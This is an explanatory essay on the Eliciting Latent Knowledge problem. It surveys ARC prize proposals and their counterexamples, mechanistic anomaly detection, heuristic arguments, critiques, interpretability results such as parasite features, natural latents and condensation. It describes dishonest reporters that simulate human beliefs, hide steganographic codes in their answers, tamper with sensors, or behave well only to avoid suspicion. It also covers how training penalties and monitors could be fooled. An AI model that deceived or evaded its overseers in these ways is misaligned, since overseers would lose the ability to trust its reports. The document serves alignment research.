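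### Usefulness to a second AI

The simulator's answers depend only on the footage, so we might reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter can create variation by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds a person would consider consistent with the footage.

Many entrants instead suggested rewarding useful variation, and ARC lists 16 individuals or teams as prizewinners for proposals of this kind. A typical version trains a second AI to guess the predictor's internal activity from the reporter's answers, and rewards the reporter when the guesses are good. A limited second AI should struggle to interpret random choices of world, whereas honest answers contain information about the predictor's state in a simple form.

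The reporter could still hide information in the wording of its answers (steganography). It could also give arbitrary answers whenever people are unsure, and use the pattern of those answers as a code. ARC thought these channels were almost always available, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals that left them open. The better proposals restricted answers to a few options and required the answers to be consistent with one another.

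To break those proposals, the Alignment Research Center had to assume that the reporter could efficiently encode a message in its choice of a whole possible world. The reporter would have plenty of freedom in describing events on the far side of the moon, but trainers could exclude such irrelevant questions. Questions about tampering are harder to exclude, because footage that might be fake leaves many details open, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reporter could then use its answer to that question, the most important one, as part of the code.

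Rewarding usefulness to people would be worse, because the simulator describes worlds that behave as people expect, so people can predict the footage very well from its descriptions. An honest report of an attack based on unfamiliar physics might leave them unable to predict what the camera will show next.

Other entrants reversed the idea and penalized reporters that another system could easily adapt to predict human behaviour, since a simulator must contain a model of people. The counterexample is an obfuscated simulator, which gives the same answers but is so scrambled that extracting its model of people could be harder than learning one from scratch.

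### Reading less of the predictor

Several prizes went to proposals that limited how much of the predictor's activity a reporter could use. If the reporter can choose what to read as it goes along, the robber who disables the camera first is again a problem, because a few values may be enough to show what the person will believe. If the reporter always has to read the same few values, honest translation may be impossible. For example, a predictor might store its conclusions as a list, and the position of "the diamond is gone" could depend on which other conclusions it had stored first.

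Another version trains many reporters and gives each a random selection of the predictor's values, in the hope that some selections will allow translation but not simulation. Suppose translation needs 1,000 particular values and simulation needs 10 others. If each selection keeps 99.9% of the values, about 37% of selections will allow translation, but only about 1% of those will prevent simulation. About four in 1,000 reporters could therefore translate but not simulate, and would have to translate honestly or fail. The method might still work at that rate, so the counterexample needs a larger gap between the number of values translation needs and the number simulation needs, or a predictor that stores its forecast in many places.

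A second network could instead compress the predictor's state before it reaches the reporter, keeping enough information to answer a set of questions but too little to reconstruct the footage. However, the compressor itself could simulate a person, work out how probable that person would find each combination of answers, and give the most probable combinations the shortest codes. This would discard everything people have no concept for, so it would compress the state better than honest translation could. The Alignment Research Center was unsure whether any system could do this in practice, since the simplest version has to list every possible world. It expected the best practical compressor to translate some things and simulate others.

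### Changing the predictor's state

Abram Demski's winning proposal tests a reporter by intervening on the predictor. When the reporter says the diamond is safe, trainers find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter say the diamond is gone. They then recompute everything that depends on the altered values and ask the reporter more questions. If the reporter reads the value that represents the diamond, its new answers should describe a believable world without the diamond. If the reporter reads the footage instead, the change should affect only what appears on the screen.

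This works best if each answer depends on a few fixed values in the predictor, which may not be true. Otherwise, a bad reporter can use one part of the predictor's state as a channel for instructions. As long as that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If it has changed, the reporter decodes the change as a message, such as "suppose the diamond has gone", and simulates a person who is imagining that. Writing the message takes a smaller change than altering the predictor's actual representation of the room, so the search for the smallest change finds the message instead. All the later answers are then believable, because they come from a simulated person answering the hypothetical question.

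Another proposal would make the predictor rely on honest translation for its own work. Partway through its computation, the predictor would pass its state through the reporter to a separate system that reasons with the human model, and then use the results. Simulating a person would gain nothing, since the predictor would have to do all the human reasoning first. But the reporter could still get useful work out of that system dishonestly, by describing an imaginary room where a computer runs a calculation the predictor needs and everything depends on the output. The system would then do the calculation to work out what happened next in the room.

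### Gradual changes and better evaluators

A simple predictor may be easy to translate honestly. Some entrants therefore proposed training a sequence of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and penalizing only the difference between successive reporters. Updating an honest reporter should then incur a smaller penalty than replacing it with a simulator. This fails if a predictor acquires a new way of reasoning, such as modelling gliders when it previously modelled only cells. Even if the new method has little influence at first, translating it honestly requires a whole new dictionary. Adding a simulator for that part alone may incur a smaller penalty, producing a reporter that is honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

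Evaluators can improve gradually too. Let H(1), H(2), ..., H(N) be increasingly careful human judgments. Trainers could teach a model to imitate all of them and hope it continues the sequence to the truth. The model might instead learn H(M), the judgment of some better evaluator who can still be fooled. If trainers label every example with its n, the model has to learn how answers depend on n, but it has no reliable way to answer for an n that never occurs in the data.

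*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) revives this approach for language models. Developers vary the quality of oversight during training and tell the model which level applies. When they use the model, they ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. ARC's objection still applies, because no training example comes from such an evaluator. However, a language model trained on many texts about expertise and error may already have a concept of an ideal evaluator, which ARC did not assume its predictor had. Experiments are needed to determine whether that concept means "someone who knows the truth" or "the best expert people could produce".

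### Why the simulator is so hard to exclude

Many of these counterexamples start with the human simulator and add something to satisfy the new penalty, such as a source of random numbers, a code or a set of corrections. Let H be the cost of the simulator, A the cost of the addition and T the cost of the direct translator. The bad reporter wins whenever

H + A < T.

If H and A depend only on the human model and the penalty, while T grows with the predictor, the bad reporter wins whenever the predictor is large enough. A new penalty that raises A can increase the predictor size at which this happens, but can prevent it only if A also grows with the predictor.

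A few of the penalties partly succeed in favouring the intended mapping. Memorizing the predictor gets harder as its description gets longer, although the simulator may only need to check the predictor's size. Removing suspicious correlations requires knowing how the predictor disagrees with people, unless a smaller model provides that knowledge. A penalty on computation time makes H grow if the training questions require ever better inference. Requirements for continuity and fixed reading positions fail because an unsuitable predictor can make even the honest reporter violate them.

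As with description length, the counterexamples show that the penalties cannot guarantee an honest reporter, but not that they would fail on a network trained in practice. The inequality holds only if the predictor is so large, or so strange, that translation is much more demanding than simulation. Some counterexamples also require other unlucky conditions, such as an efficient way to hide messages in possible worlds. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that ELK has a solution even in the worst case at perhaps 50%. He and his colleagues also thought it plausible that a combination of their imperfect methods would work in practice for ontology identification, though almost certainly not for large predictors that run their own learning processes.

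A penalty could be useful even if it led the reporter to translate only some of the time. The reporter that stops at the first convenient argument, for example, must be able to translate in order to look for evidence that the diamond is really safe. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking people with AI assistance to do as well as they can on the penalized training task, using any tools the training process can find for them. If one of those tools is a direct translator, people could keep it and discard the shortcuts. The researchers thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that better penalties would make this possible. They also wanted to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent, which might show whether the consistency comes from real correspondence or from a search for convincing stories.

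### Using several reporters

If someone gave Christiano and colleagues a powerful AI with little warning, they would train many reporters and reject a plan if any of the reporters indicated tampering. They would vary the penalties, network designs, optimization methods and the people who supplied the labels. They would also withhold some of the data from the predictor so that it could not infer with certainty what the evaluators knew.

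The rule relies on reporters' mistakes tending to go in one direction. A reporter that did well in training and then fails has most likely started to report what a person would believe, so it will wrongly say that everything is fine. When reporters disagree, the one that raises an alarm is therefore more likely to be right, even if it is in the minority. This stops being true if trainers reward alarming answers, or reward reporters simply for being different.

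Some entrants for the prize proposed the opposite rule, keeping the reporters that agree with most of the others. That would help only if enough of the reporters were honest, and human simulators would also agree closely with one another. The alarm rule needs only one honest reporter, but it rejects a safe plan whenever any reporter raises a false alarm. If 20 reporters each raise false alarms on 1% of safe plans, independently of one another, the rule rejects about 18% of safe plans.

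Canavan and colleagues combined several unsupervised probes, hoping that at least one would detect truth even if the most prominent feature was something else. They also combined the search for consistency with labels from easier tasks. Both approaches sometimes did better than existing methods, but neither was reliable. They had to tell true statements from false ones, and mistakes in either direction counted. ARC's alarm rule has an easier task because it can tolerate many false alarms, but it still fails if every reporter in the group has learned to simulate people.

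## Judging a mapping by the explanation for its consistency

If a diamond is in the room after ten minutes, people expect it to be there after eleven. Both reporters' answers will usually fit this expectation, so Christiano and colleagues suggest examining why they do. The predictor must contain some structure that keeps diamonds in place in its predictions, or its forecasts would be poor. The direct translator's answers are consistent because they expose that structure, while the human simulator's are consistent largely because it searches the person's model for a story that fits the footage.

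A "reason" in this sense is a way of checking that the answers will probably be consistent. The crudest way is to run the predictor and reporter on many inputs and look at the results. But if one neuron represents "diamond in the room at 10 minutes" and another represents "diamond in the room at 11 minutes", a large weight between them could explain why the answers are consistent, and checking that weight would be much quicker. It might also be necessary to check how active the two neurons usually are.

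Training could then select a reporter together with an explanation for its consistency. Christiano and colleagues suggest preferring simple explanations, in the hope that the translator's consistency follows from a few local facts about the predictor. The simulator's consistency should take longer to explain, because the explanation must first derive the correlations in the footage and then show how the simulator turns them into consistent answers. Trainers could also prefer explanations that depend on the predictor rather than the reporter, though nobody knows how to define this preference.

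The third proposal treats the reason as evidence for the hypothesis H that the predictor and the person are reasoning about the same reality and that the reporter correctly matches the parts of their models. If the odds of H are initially one to a million, and a particular reason is ten million times more likely under H than for a random reporter, finding it raises the odds to ten to one in favour. The simulator's consistency would be much weaker evidence, because its search tends to produce consistent answers whether or not H is true.

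In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about this approach, although they could not say exactly what counted as a reason for a reporter's consistency. They thought the approach might be hard to game, because if a reporter worked out what the trainers were checking and adjusted its answers to match, that calculation would be part of the reason for its consistency.

### The same picture for a different reason

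By late 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working almost entirely on this idea, in a form that no longer needed a reporter. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, written by Christiano, starts with a set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. The predictor's forecasts for these situations have a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form an image of a diamond, cameras at different angles agree, and the diamond looks the same from moment to moment.

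ARC wants an explanation, π, of how the predictor's weights produce this pattern. If the predictor simulates physics, π might be that the cameras pick up photons reflected from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same, so the picture stays the same too.

Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames. The footage looks the same, but π no longer explains why, because the atoms on the pedestal have changed. The footage looks the same because the robber made a fake that reflects light in the same way. If the robber tampers with the camera instead, π fails because the camera no longer records photons from the pedestal.

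Even a replica with every atom in the right place would not fit π. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because their arrangement is stable under small disturbances. Here the robber caused a huge disturbance and engineered it to end in the same arrangement. Christiano suggests that if a robber did something that left the normal explanation intact, we could plausibly define it as not stealing the diamond.

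ARC calls this method mechanistic anomaly detection. Trainers find π using the trusted situations, then reject any plan where the diamond appears on camera for a different reason. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. This method checks whether the network handles an input by the usual mechanism, regardless of how unusual the input looks.

The method doesn't require anyone to build c or specify which of the predictor's variables make up a diamond, because the trusted situations and the camera together pick out the usual cause of the picture, however the predictor represents it. Training doesn't have to choose between c and c*, so it no longer matters which has the shorter description. However, π still has to capture the relevant structure in the predictor, so it might be as long as c and just as hard to find. The method can also only show whether the picture has its usual cause,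 though that may be enough to detect a stolen diamond.

### Estimates that can be revised

Christiano does not expect anyone to prove that a complex predictor's weights make it predict that diamonds stay where they are. ARC is instead trying to formalize heuristic arguments, which produce estimates that further arguments can revise. A central example is the presumption of independence, which treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu of ARC, describes the hope that formalizing such reasoning will allow a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

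Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. Near one billion, about 1 number in 21 is prime. If we treat n and n + 2 as independent, both should be prime about once in 430 cases. But if n is odd, n + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimate to about 1 in 215. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 1 in 286. These estimates don't prove anything about twin primes, but each correction improves the estimate by adding structure that the previous one left out.

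The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* applies the idea to a person who sees only the output of two sensors in the Game of Life. Suppose each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, the first would fire and the second would follow after a given delay on 0.0001% of steps. If this happens on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often, something must connect the sensors. In a model that tracks every cell, the explanation is that gliders travel from one sensor to the other.

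A person could use this correlation to point to gliders without knowing what they look like. About 1% of the matches would be coincidences, as when two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors at the right times. An anomaly detector would have to recognize that the usual explanation does not apply to those cases. The human simulator does not fit the definition, because what a person would infer from the sensors is not what makes them fire.

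### Rare defences look like tampering

A predictor may have many reasons to forecast a picture of a diamond, and tampering may have a small probability even in carefully chosen situations. Christiano therefore proposes setting a limit, ε, on how much of the pattern bad reasons could explain. The detector considers every set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the pattern in training, and flags a new case if any of those sets fails to explain that case.

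Suppose that in 97% of the training cases where the diamond appears safe, nobody tried to steal it. In 2.99% the vault stopped a robber, and in 0.01% someone tampered with the sensors. If ε is 0.1%, a set can leave out tampering but not the vault's defences, so the detector flags tampering and accepts a successful defence. But if defences account for only 0.05% of the cases, a set can leave them out too, and the detector flags them as well.

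This is a serious problem because people want a powerful AI to find defences that never occurred in training. A commenter on Christiano's post thought that in most important cases, we would want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. Christiano agrees that the detector might work too well, but notes that an AI could still be very capable even if it had to keep the diamond visible through the usual mechanism.

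His proposed solution is to add a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. If the vault stops the robber, the diamond is safe, which explains the normal readings from both the camera and the plate. The detector now looks for an explanation that accounts for each reading in the new case but for as little as possible of the correlation between the two sensors in training. If the robber tampered with the sensors, that tampering explains each reading but leaves the correlation unexplained, because tampering contributed almost nothing to it. If the vault stopped the robber, explaining either reading requires the diamond to be safe, which also explains the correlation. The detector therefore flags only the tampering. Christiano put this idea on hold until ARC knew more about how its explanations would work.

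Researchers can test simpler versions on existing networks. Christiano suggests training a network to respond to a hidden trigger (a backdoor) and then trying to detect the inputs that activate it. He argues that current models pose hard anomaly-detection problems but not hard cases of ELK. Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, tested detectors on language models and concluded that the detectors might be useful when little is at stake. For high-stakes uses, they thought both the detectors and the methods for evaluating them would probably have to improve.

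### Objections from a former ARC researcher

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. His greatest concern in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) is facts that a network has learned from data. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. Its weights contain no deeper reason, so an explanation of its behaviour has to treat this pattern as a basic fact. But if an explanation can also treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as a basic fact, it could miss that a model behaves well only to avoid suspicion.

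Demanding deeper explanations causes a different problem. A model might include the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without including any theory that connects them. A search for the best explanation could use up its available computation finding Newton's theory of gravity, and never reach the facts that would reveal deception.

Explanations in terms of goals are also risky. People explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent employees have the job of putting it there. Someone could explain the diamond on the screen by saying that a competent AI has the goal of making the cameras show one. That explanation would be true whether the AI was guarding the diamond or faking the picture.

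In a second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm to shoot down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place. He doubts that a detector could classify this as the usual reason for seeing a diamond and still flag tampering. He suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill might cause a false alarm, while others at ARC expected that only something stranger would.

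ARC had also proposed detecting tampering by removing some of the AI's actions, since incomplete tampering often leaves contradictory evidence. If we remove half of an honest AI's actions, the robber may succeed but the cameras will still agree, whereas if we remove half of a tampering AI's actions, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. Matolcsi considers this clever but gives cases in which it fails. An AI could hire people to do all the tampering, so removing some of its own actions might not leave the tampering incomplete. An honest AI could also be protecting the cameras from a robber, and removing half its actions would then make the cameras disagree. ARC acknowledged this second case and had no solution. Matolcsi also could not see how heuristic arguments would help decide what to remove.

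An ARC researcher replied that false positives and facts learned from data were among the objections that worried them most. The researcher still thought a theory of heuristic arguments that worked on neural networks would be valuable, even if its planned uses changed. A more detailed ARC reply in 2026, in the discussion of Matolcsi's post, is clearer about learned facts. ARC now aims to explain everything about a network's own computation and to learn from observation only facts about the network's data, preferably simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few of a model's parameters to represent, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

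This makes the distinction less arbitrary but the task more ambitious. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to find an explanation that also has roughly a trillion. The reply concedes that an aligned AI might still fail to align another AI that it builds. It does not answer the objection about nanobots, because even a complete explanation of the network would not determine which unusual events should count as anomalies.

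### What remains of the original aim

In 2025 and 2026, ARC has concentrated on estimating how a network behaves by analysing its weights. Its guiding conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network, some "mechanistic" estimation method does at least as well as random sampling, on average over random networks of that type. "Mechanistic" roughly means that the method never relies on unseen behaviour resembling observed behaviour.

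The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates the difference with a function that is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. The task is to estimate its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰. Suppose we check 1,000 of them and the values add up to 40. Sampling gives 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic method might treat the unchecked values as independent and averaging zero, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. It would be useful to be similarly cautious about assuming that unchecked cases resemble checked ones when a network behaves well only when someone is testing it.

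ARC has an estimation algorithm that beats sampling for simple networks with random weights, and has launched a public contest to improve such methods. Trained networks are harder because their weights contain structure that random weights lack. ARC hopes to detect this structure as training creates it and use it to improve the estimates, but it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of this.

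The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2026 overview lists anomaly detection as optional and mostly deprioritized. Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, though many at ARC remain optimistic about it. Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he still expects explanations to help trainers define losses in terms of what causes a regularity. ARC has done little work on this recently because he thinks the main bottleneck will be finding explanations at all. In 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already identified finding explanations as the likely main technical risk.

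Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He gives less than even odds that finding these explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena. He also gives about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Matolcsi put the ambitious plan's chance of success at about zero.

ARC's main plan is now to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to reduce that estimate. This requires a precise function that scores the model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. If the function scores states of the world rather than only what people can see, ARC again faces the problem of finding c. ARC's overview describes the choice of what to align a model to as the most neglected part of its agenda. Anomaly detection might have made c unnecessary,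 but ARC has largely set that approach aside for now.

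## When two world models share concepts, and when a mapping between them is unique

Anyone looking for c also needs a way to recognize it. The indirect mapping c* is the best-known wrong candidate, but a large predictor can contain many others. Some fit the labelled answers by accident, and a flexible enough search can construct a mapping that fits almost anything. The alternative is to look for conditions under which two world models must share a concept, so that only one mapping between them is possible.

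### Interpretations that make any answer true

In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what its words refer to. We can think of reporter training as a search for an interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true, where the words can refer to any of the predictor's variables. The intended interpretation assigns "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds. A scrambled one might assign it to the representation of eggs, and reassign "vault" and "thief" so that the answers are still true. In the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used scrambled interpretations to argue that making all our statements true isn't enough to settle what our words refer to.

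Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some" and "not", has an interpretation that makes every sentence true. Logicians know procedures for constructing one. A reporter could therefore predict what the teacher would say and then construct an interpretation of the predictor's variables that makes that answer true. This reporter would formally be a translator, because it would read the predictor's state and use a dictionary. But its dictionary would depend on the answer, and it could just as easily construct one that makes "the diamond is safe" true after a theft.

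Even without such a procedure, parts of a large predictor can match the labels by chance. Suppose it has a million yes-or-no variables that behave like coin flips, and people label 20 situations. Each variable matches all the labels with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so we should expect about one accidental match. With 40 labels, an accidental match is very unlikely. But if the reporter can also use rules such as "an odd number of these three variables are on", there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ such rules, and about 150,000 of them will match all 40 labels.

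More labels would eliminate these accidents, but they would not rule out a reporter that constructs a new interpretation for each answer. One response is to have people who have studied the network's internals label parts of the network instead. They could train a reporter to describe particular groups of neurons, and could follow each variable from the point in training where it first appears. This would connect the reporter's descriptions to the network's structure, but the people labelling it would already have to be good at ontology identification.

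### Any algorithm in any network

Interpretability researchers often use a stricter test, called causal abstraction, which involves changing the network's internal state. Suppose we think a network solves a task using an algorithm with a certain intermediate variable. We run the algorithm on one input, but give the variable the value it would have on a second input. We then make the corresponding change in the network. If the algorithm's and the network's outputs match for every pair of inputs, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

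To make the replacement, we need to know where the network stores the variable. An alignment map is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activity in new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. We replace those coordinates, convert the result back into layer activity and let the network finish its computation. Researchers train the map to make the outputs match as often as possible.

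In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, if the map can be any invertible function, then every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that solves the task. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that no two inputs produce the same activity in any layer, and that every layer has some activity that would produce each possible output. They also assume that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

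The second and third assumptions suggest why. If each input produces a unique pattern of activity in the network, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from that pattern and look up the value of the algorithm's variable. After the replacement, the map can convert the new coordinates into whatever activity produces the required output. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network supplies only a label for the input and a way to produce an answer. Sutter and colleagues accept that this is a form of extreme overfitting.

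They then tested whether training could find such maps. In one task, a language model reads a sentence that introduces two people and says that one of them gave something away, and has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has a variable that records the order of the names. Of the Pythia models tested, which had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map achieved near-perfect alignment from the start of training.

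These results go further than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. They also show what could make the test informative again. Linear maps, which can only form weighted sums of the neurons' activity, followed the large model's real performance much more closely. The non-linear map failed on test sentences when their names differed from those in the training sentences, which suggests that it had memorized facts about particular names.

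Neither restriction is enough to identify c. Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify their preference for linear maps, and other researchers have found evidence that networks store some information non-linearly. Penalizing complicated maps may favour the wrong one because, as in the simplicity argument, the intended mapping may be more complicated. Testing the map on new cases would catch a lookup table but not a human simulator.

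### A linear map can connect unrelated things

Linear maps can also pass the test for the wrong reason, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features*. They considered a false rule of English in which male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones, so that "the woman next to the counter" continues with "are". A competent language model does not follow this rule, but it does represent the subject's gender. A linear map can connect that representation to the separate part of the model's activity that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

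A simplified version with two numbers shows how. Let g be −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let the model choose "is" when n is positive and "are" when n is negative. Both subjects are singular, so n is 1 in both sentences. The coordinates u = g and w = n + g describe the same state, so n = w − u. The test replaces u and leaves w unchanged.

| Original sentence | u and w | New value of u | Resulting n | Verb |
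|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man ... | −1 and 0 | +1, from "woman" | −1 | are |
| The woman ... | +1 and 2 | −1, from "man" | 3 | is |

Both replacements give the verb that the false rule predicts, even though the model continues both sentences with "is". The choice of coordinates created the connection. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction in the activity separates two groups of inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output, even if the two directions are unrelated.

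Their second case is the one carried from the units to the tens when adding numbers such as 27 and 64. An earlier benchmark had proposed that language models might store a variable for this. Using rotations, the usual kind of alignment map, the researchers could not find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B. When they added a linear transformation of just two coordinates, they found one that seemed to control the tens digit. But the model apparently hardly needed those two dimensions, because removing them only lowered its accuracy on additions from 99.1% to 98.8%. This isn't conclusive, since networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

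The geometry was a clearer sign. For both parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. For a real rule, agreement between a singular or plural subject and its verb, the two directions could line up. This check could also be useful for a diamond variable. But the definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent, and the paper leaves this requirement partly informal. We know that gender does not affect English verbs, but in an unfamiliar world model we may not know which connections are real.

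### Matching states by how they behave

De Blanc's matching method, which he tried on the agent in the corridor, also relies on how a model behaves, but it compares two complete models. It searches for a function φ that translates states of the new model into states of the old one, and a second function that translates old states into new ones. To predict what an action will do in the new model, we should be able to translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The same should work in the other direction, and translated states should predict the same sensor readings as the originals. Computer scientists call two systems bisimilar if each can match the other step by step in this way. De Blanc chose the pair of functions that came closest to meeting these conditions, measured by the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual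 probabilities.

In the best of ten runs, φ matched the two ends of the five-position corridor to the two ends of the four-position one, and divided the middle position almost equally between the two old middle positions. The agent's original goal was to stand at the right-hand end, and the translated goal gave full value to the new right-hand end and none to any other position. De Blanc's remark that translating a state there and back nearly recovered it is true at the ends, but the middle position of the longer corridor came back as itself with a probability of only 0.28.

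The method needs no labelled answers because it matches the two models by their structure, but this means it cannot distinguish between mappings that fit the structure equally well. For example, if a ring is in one of two identical cupboards that the agent never opens, swapping the cupboards changes neither the sensor readings nor the effect of any action, so a mapping that swaps them scores as well as one that doesn't. If the owner wants the ring to be in the left cupboard, structure alone cannot determine which cupboard that is in the new model. The search also found several local optima, even in a corridor with five positions.

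### Concepts that any good model must contain

People's goals often depend on facts like the ring's location, which their observations may never reveal. *The Pointers Problem* illustrates this with an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in a country that the pictures don't show, so the person ranks that world level with an otherwise similar one, despite caring a great deal about the difference. Ranking the pictures therefore gives the wrong values, and ranking the worlds themselves requires a pointer from the person's concept to something in the AI's model. Wentworth's problem is how to construct that pointer. The concept might correspond to nothing in the AI's model, and even if it has a counterpart there, someone still has to find it.

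Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, address the question of when a correspondence must exist. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them using different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's happens to be. They prove that she can be sure of this only if Λ meets two conditions:

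- Mediation: once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. One example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. Measuring any reasonably large region gives almost exactly the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, the detailed motion of molecules in one region is almost no help in predicting their motion in a distant one.

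Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent variable also satisfies mediation, so it carries all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ each contain the value of Alice's variable, so this shared information includes that value, and Bob's variable must determine it. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable. For Alice's concept to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each observable must determine it on its own, which is the redundancy condition.

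Real concepts usually meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the average uncertainty about the latent variable that remains after seeing either observable. The mediation error, ε_med, measures how far the two observables are from being independent once we know the latent variable. If one variable approximately mediates and another is approximately redundant, the first determines the second with a remaining uncertainty of at most

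ε_med + 2 × ε_red.

In the paper's example, a coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common (the median result), then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once we know it. The more common side is nearly redundant, since both batches usually give the same result. They tend to disagree only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of about 6%, and in those cases there is about one bit of uncertainty. An exact calculation gives a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, any model given the bias can therefore predict Carol's result with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

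The guarantee also depends on how we divide up the observations. If we roll a die with an unknown bias 1,000 times, treating each roll as a separate observable gives a poor guarantee, because the error bound grows with the number of observables. Treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another gives a much better guarantee, because either half is enough to estimate the bias.

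### The natural latent of two hacked cameras

We can apply the same conditions to the vault. Suppose two cameras watch the pedestal and produce the pictures X₁ and X₂. Thieves take the diamond 1% of the time, and in 2% of those thefts they hack both cameras to show a diamond. Otherwise, the pictures are accurate.

| Possible latent variable | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the cameras show a diamond | 0 | 0 |
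| Whether the diamond is there | 0.0014 bits | 0.0027 bits |

What the cameras show is an exact natural latent, but the diamond's presence is only an approximate one. We can tell from either picture what both cameras show, but not whether a thief has hacked both and taken the diamond. Mediation also fails, because thieves hack both cameras or neither, so even if we know that the diamond is gone, we can still infer from one picture exactly what the other shows. The mediation error is small only because thefts and hacks are rare.

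The errors for the real diamond are tiny because only one case in 5,000 is a successful hack. The theorem guarantees that any mediating variable determines whether the diamond is there to within about 0.0055 bits. But a variable that records only what the cameras show meets this guarantee, and translating it as "the diamond is there" is wrong in every successful hack. Average error in bits is therefore a poor measure of safety when the failures that matter are rare.

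We would get a different result if we chose observables that no camera records, such as the contents of the pedestal at two different moments. But the theorem requires both agents to make the same predictions about the observables, and a predictor that understands an unfamiliar attack will often disagree with people about what is on the pedestal. Natural latents therefore explain well why a person and an AI should both have the concept of temperature, but they are much less useful for telling a diamond from a perfect imitation.

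### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by every observable, but most concepts apply to only some of what we observe and often overlap with other concepts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, introduced in 2025, deals with systems of such concepts.

The theory is about how to organize information so that questions can be answered by reading as little of it as possible. The information is like a set of notebooks at an information desk, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk has to fetch every notebook labelled with any of them, and the quantity to minimize is the total amount of text in those notebooks. Ordinary data compression instead minimizes the length of the whole library, and may produce one dense file that the clerk has to decode completely to answer any question.

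Suppose the answers to questions 1 and 2 each take 15 bits, of which 10 are common to both. There are several ways to arrange them:

| Arrangement | Question 1 | Question 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 20 bits | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| A complete notebook for each question | 15 bits | 15 bits | 30 bits |
| One shared notebook and two private ones | 15 bits | 15 bits | 20 bits |

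Only the last arrangement keeps the total length of the fetched notebooks as low as possible for every set of questions. Eisenstat calls this a perfect condensation. In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables and the answers are observed variables. A notebook's length corresponds to the information a latent variable adds once we know the broader variables above it. For example, a notebook on fluid mechanics can be shorter if the clerk also fetches one on differential equations.

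If two people find perfect condensations of the same observed variables, their concepts correspond. More precisely, each latent variable in one system, together with all the broader ones above it, determines the corresponding group in the other, and vice versa. The agreement result for natural latents is a special case, in which one variable contributes to every observation. Condensation also keeps the information specific to a single observation, and it can describe a hierarchy of concepts shared by different groups of observations.

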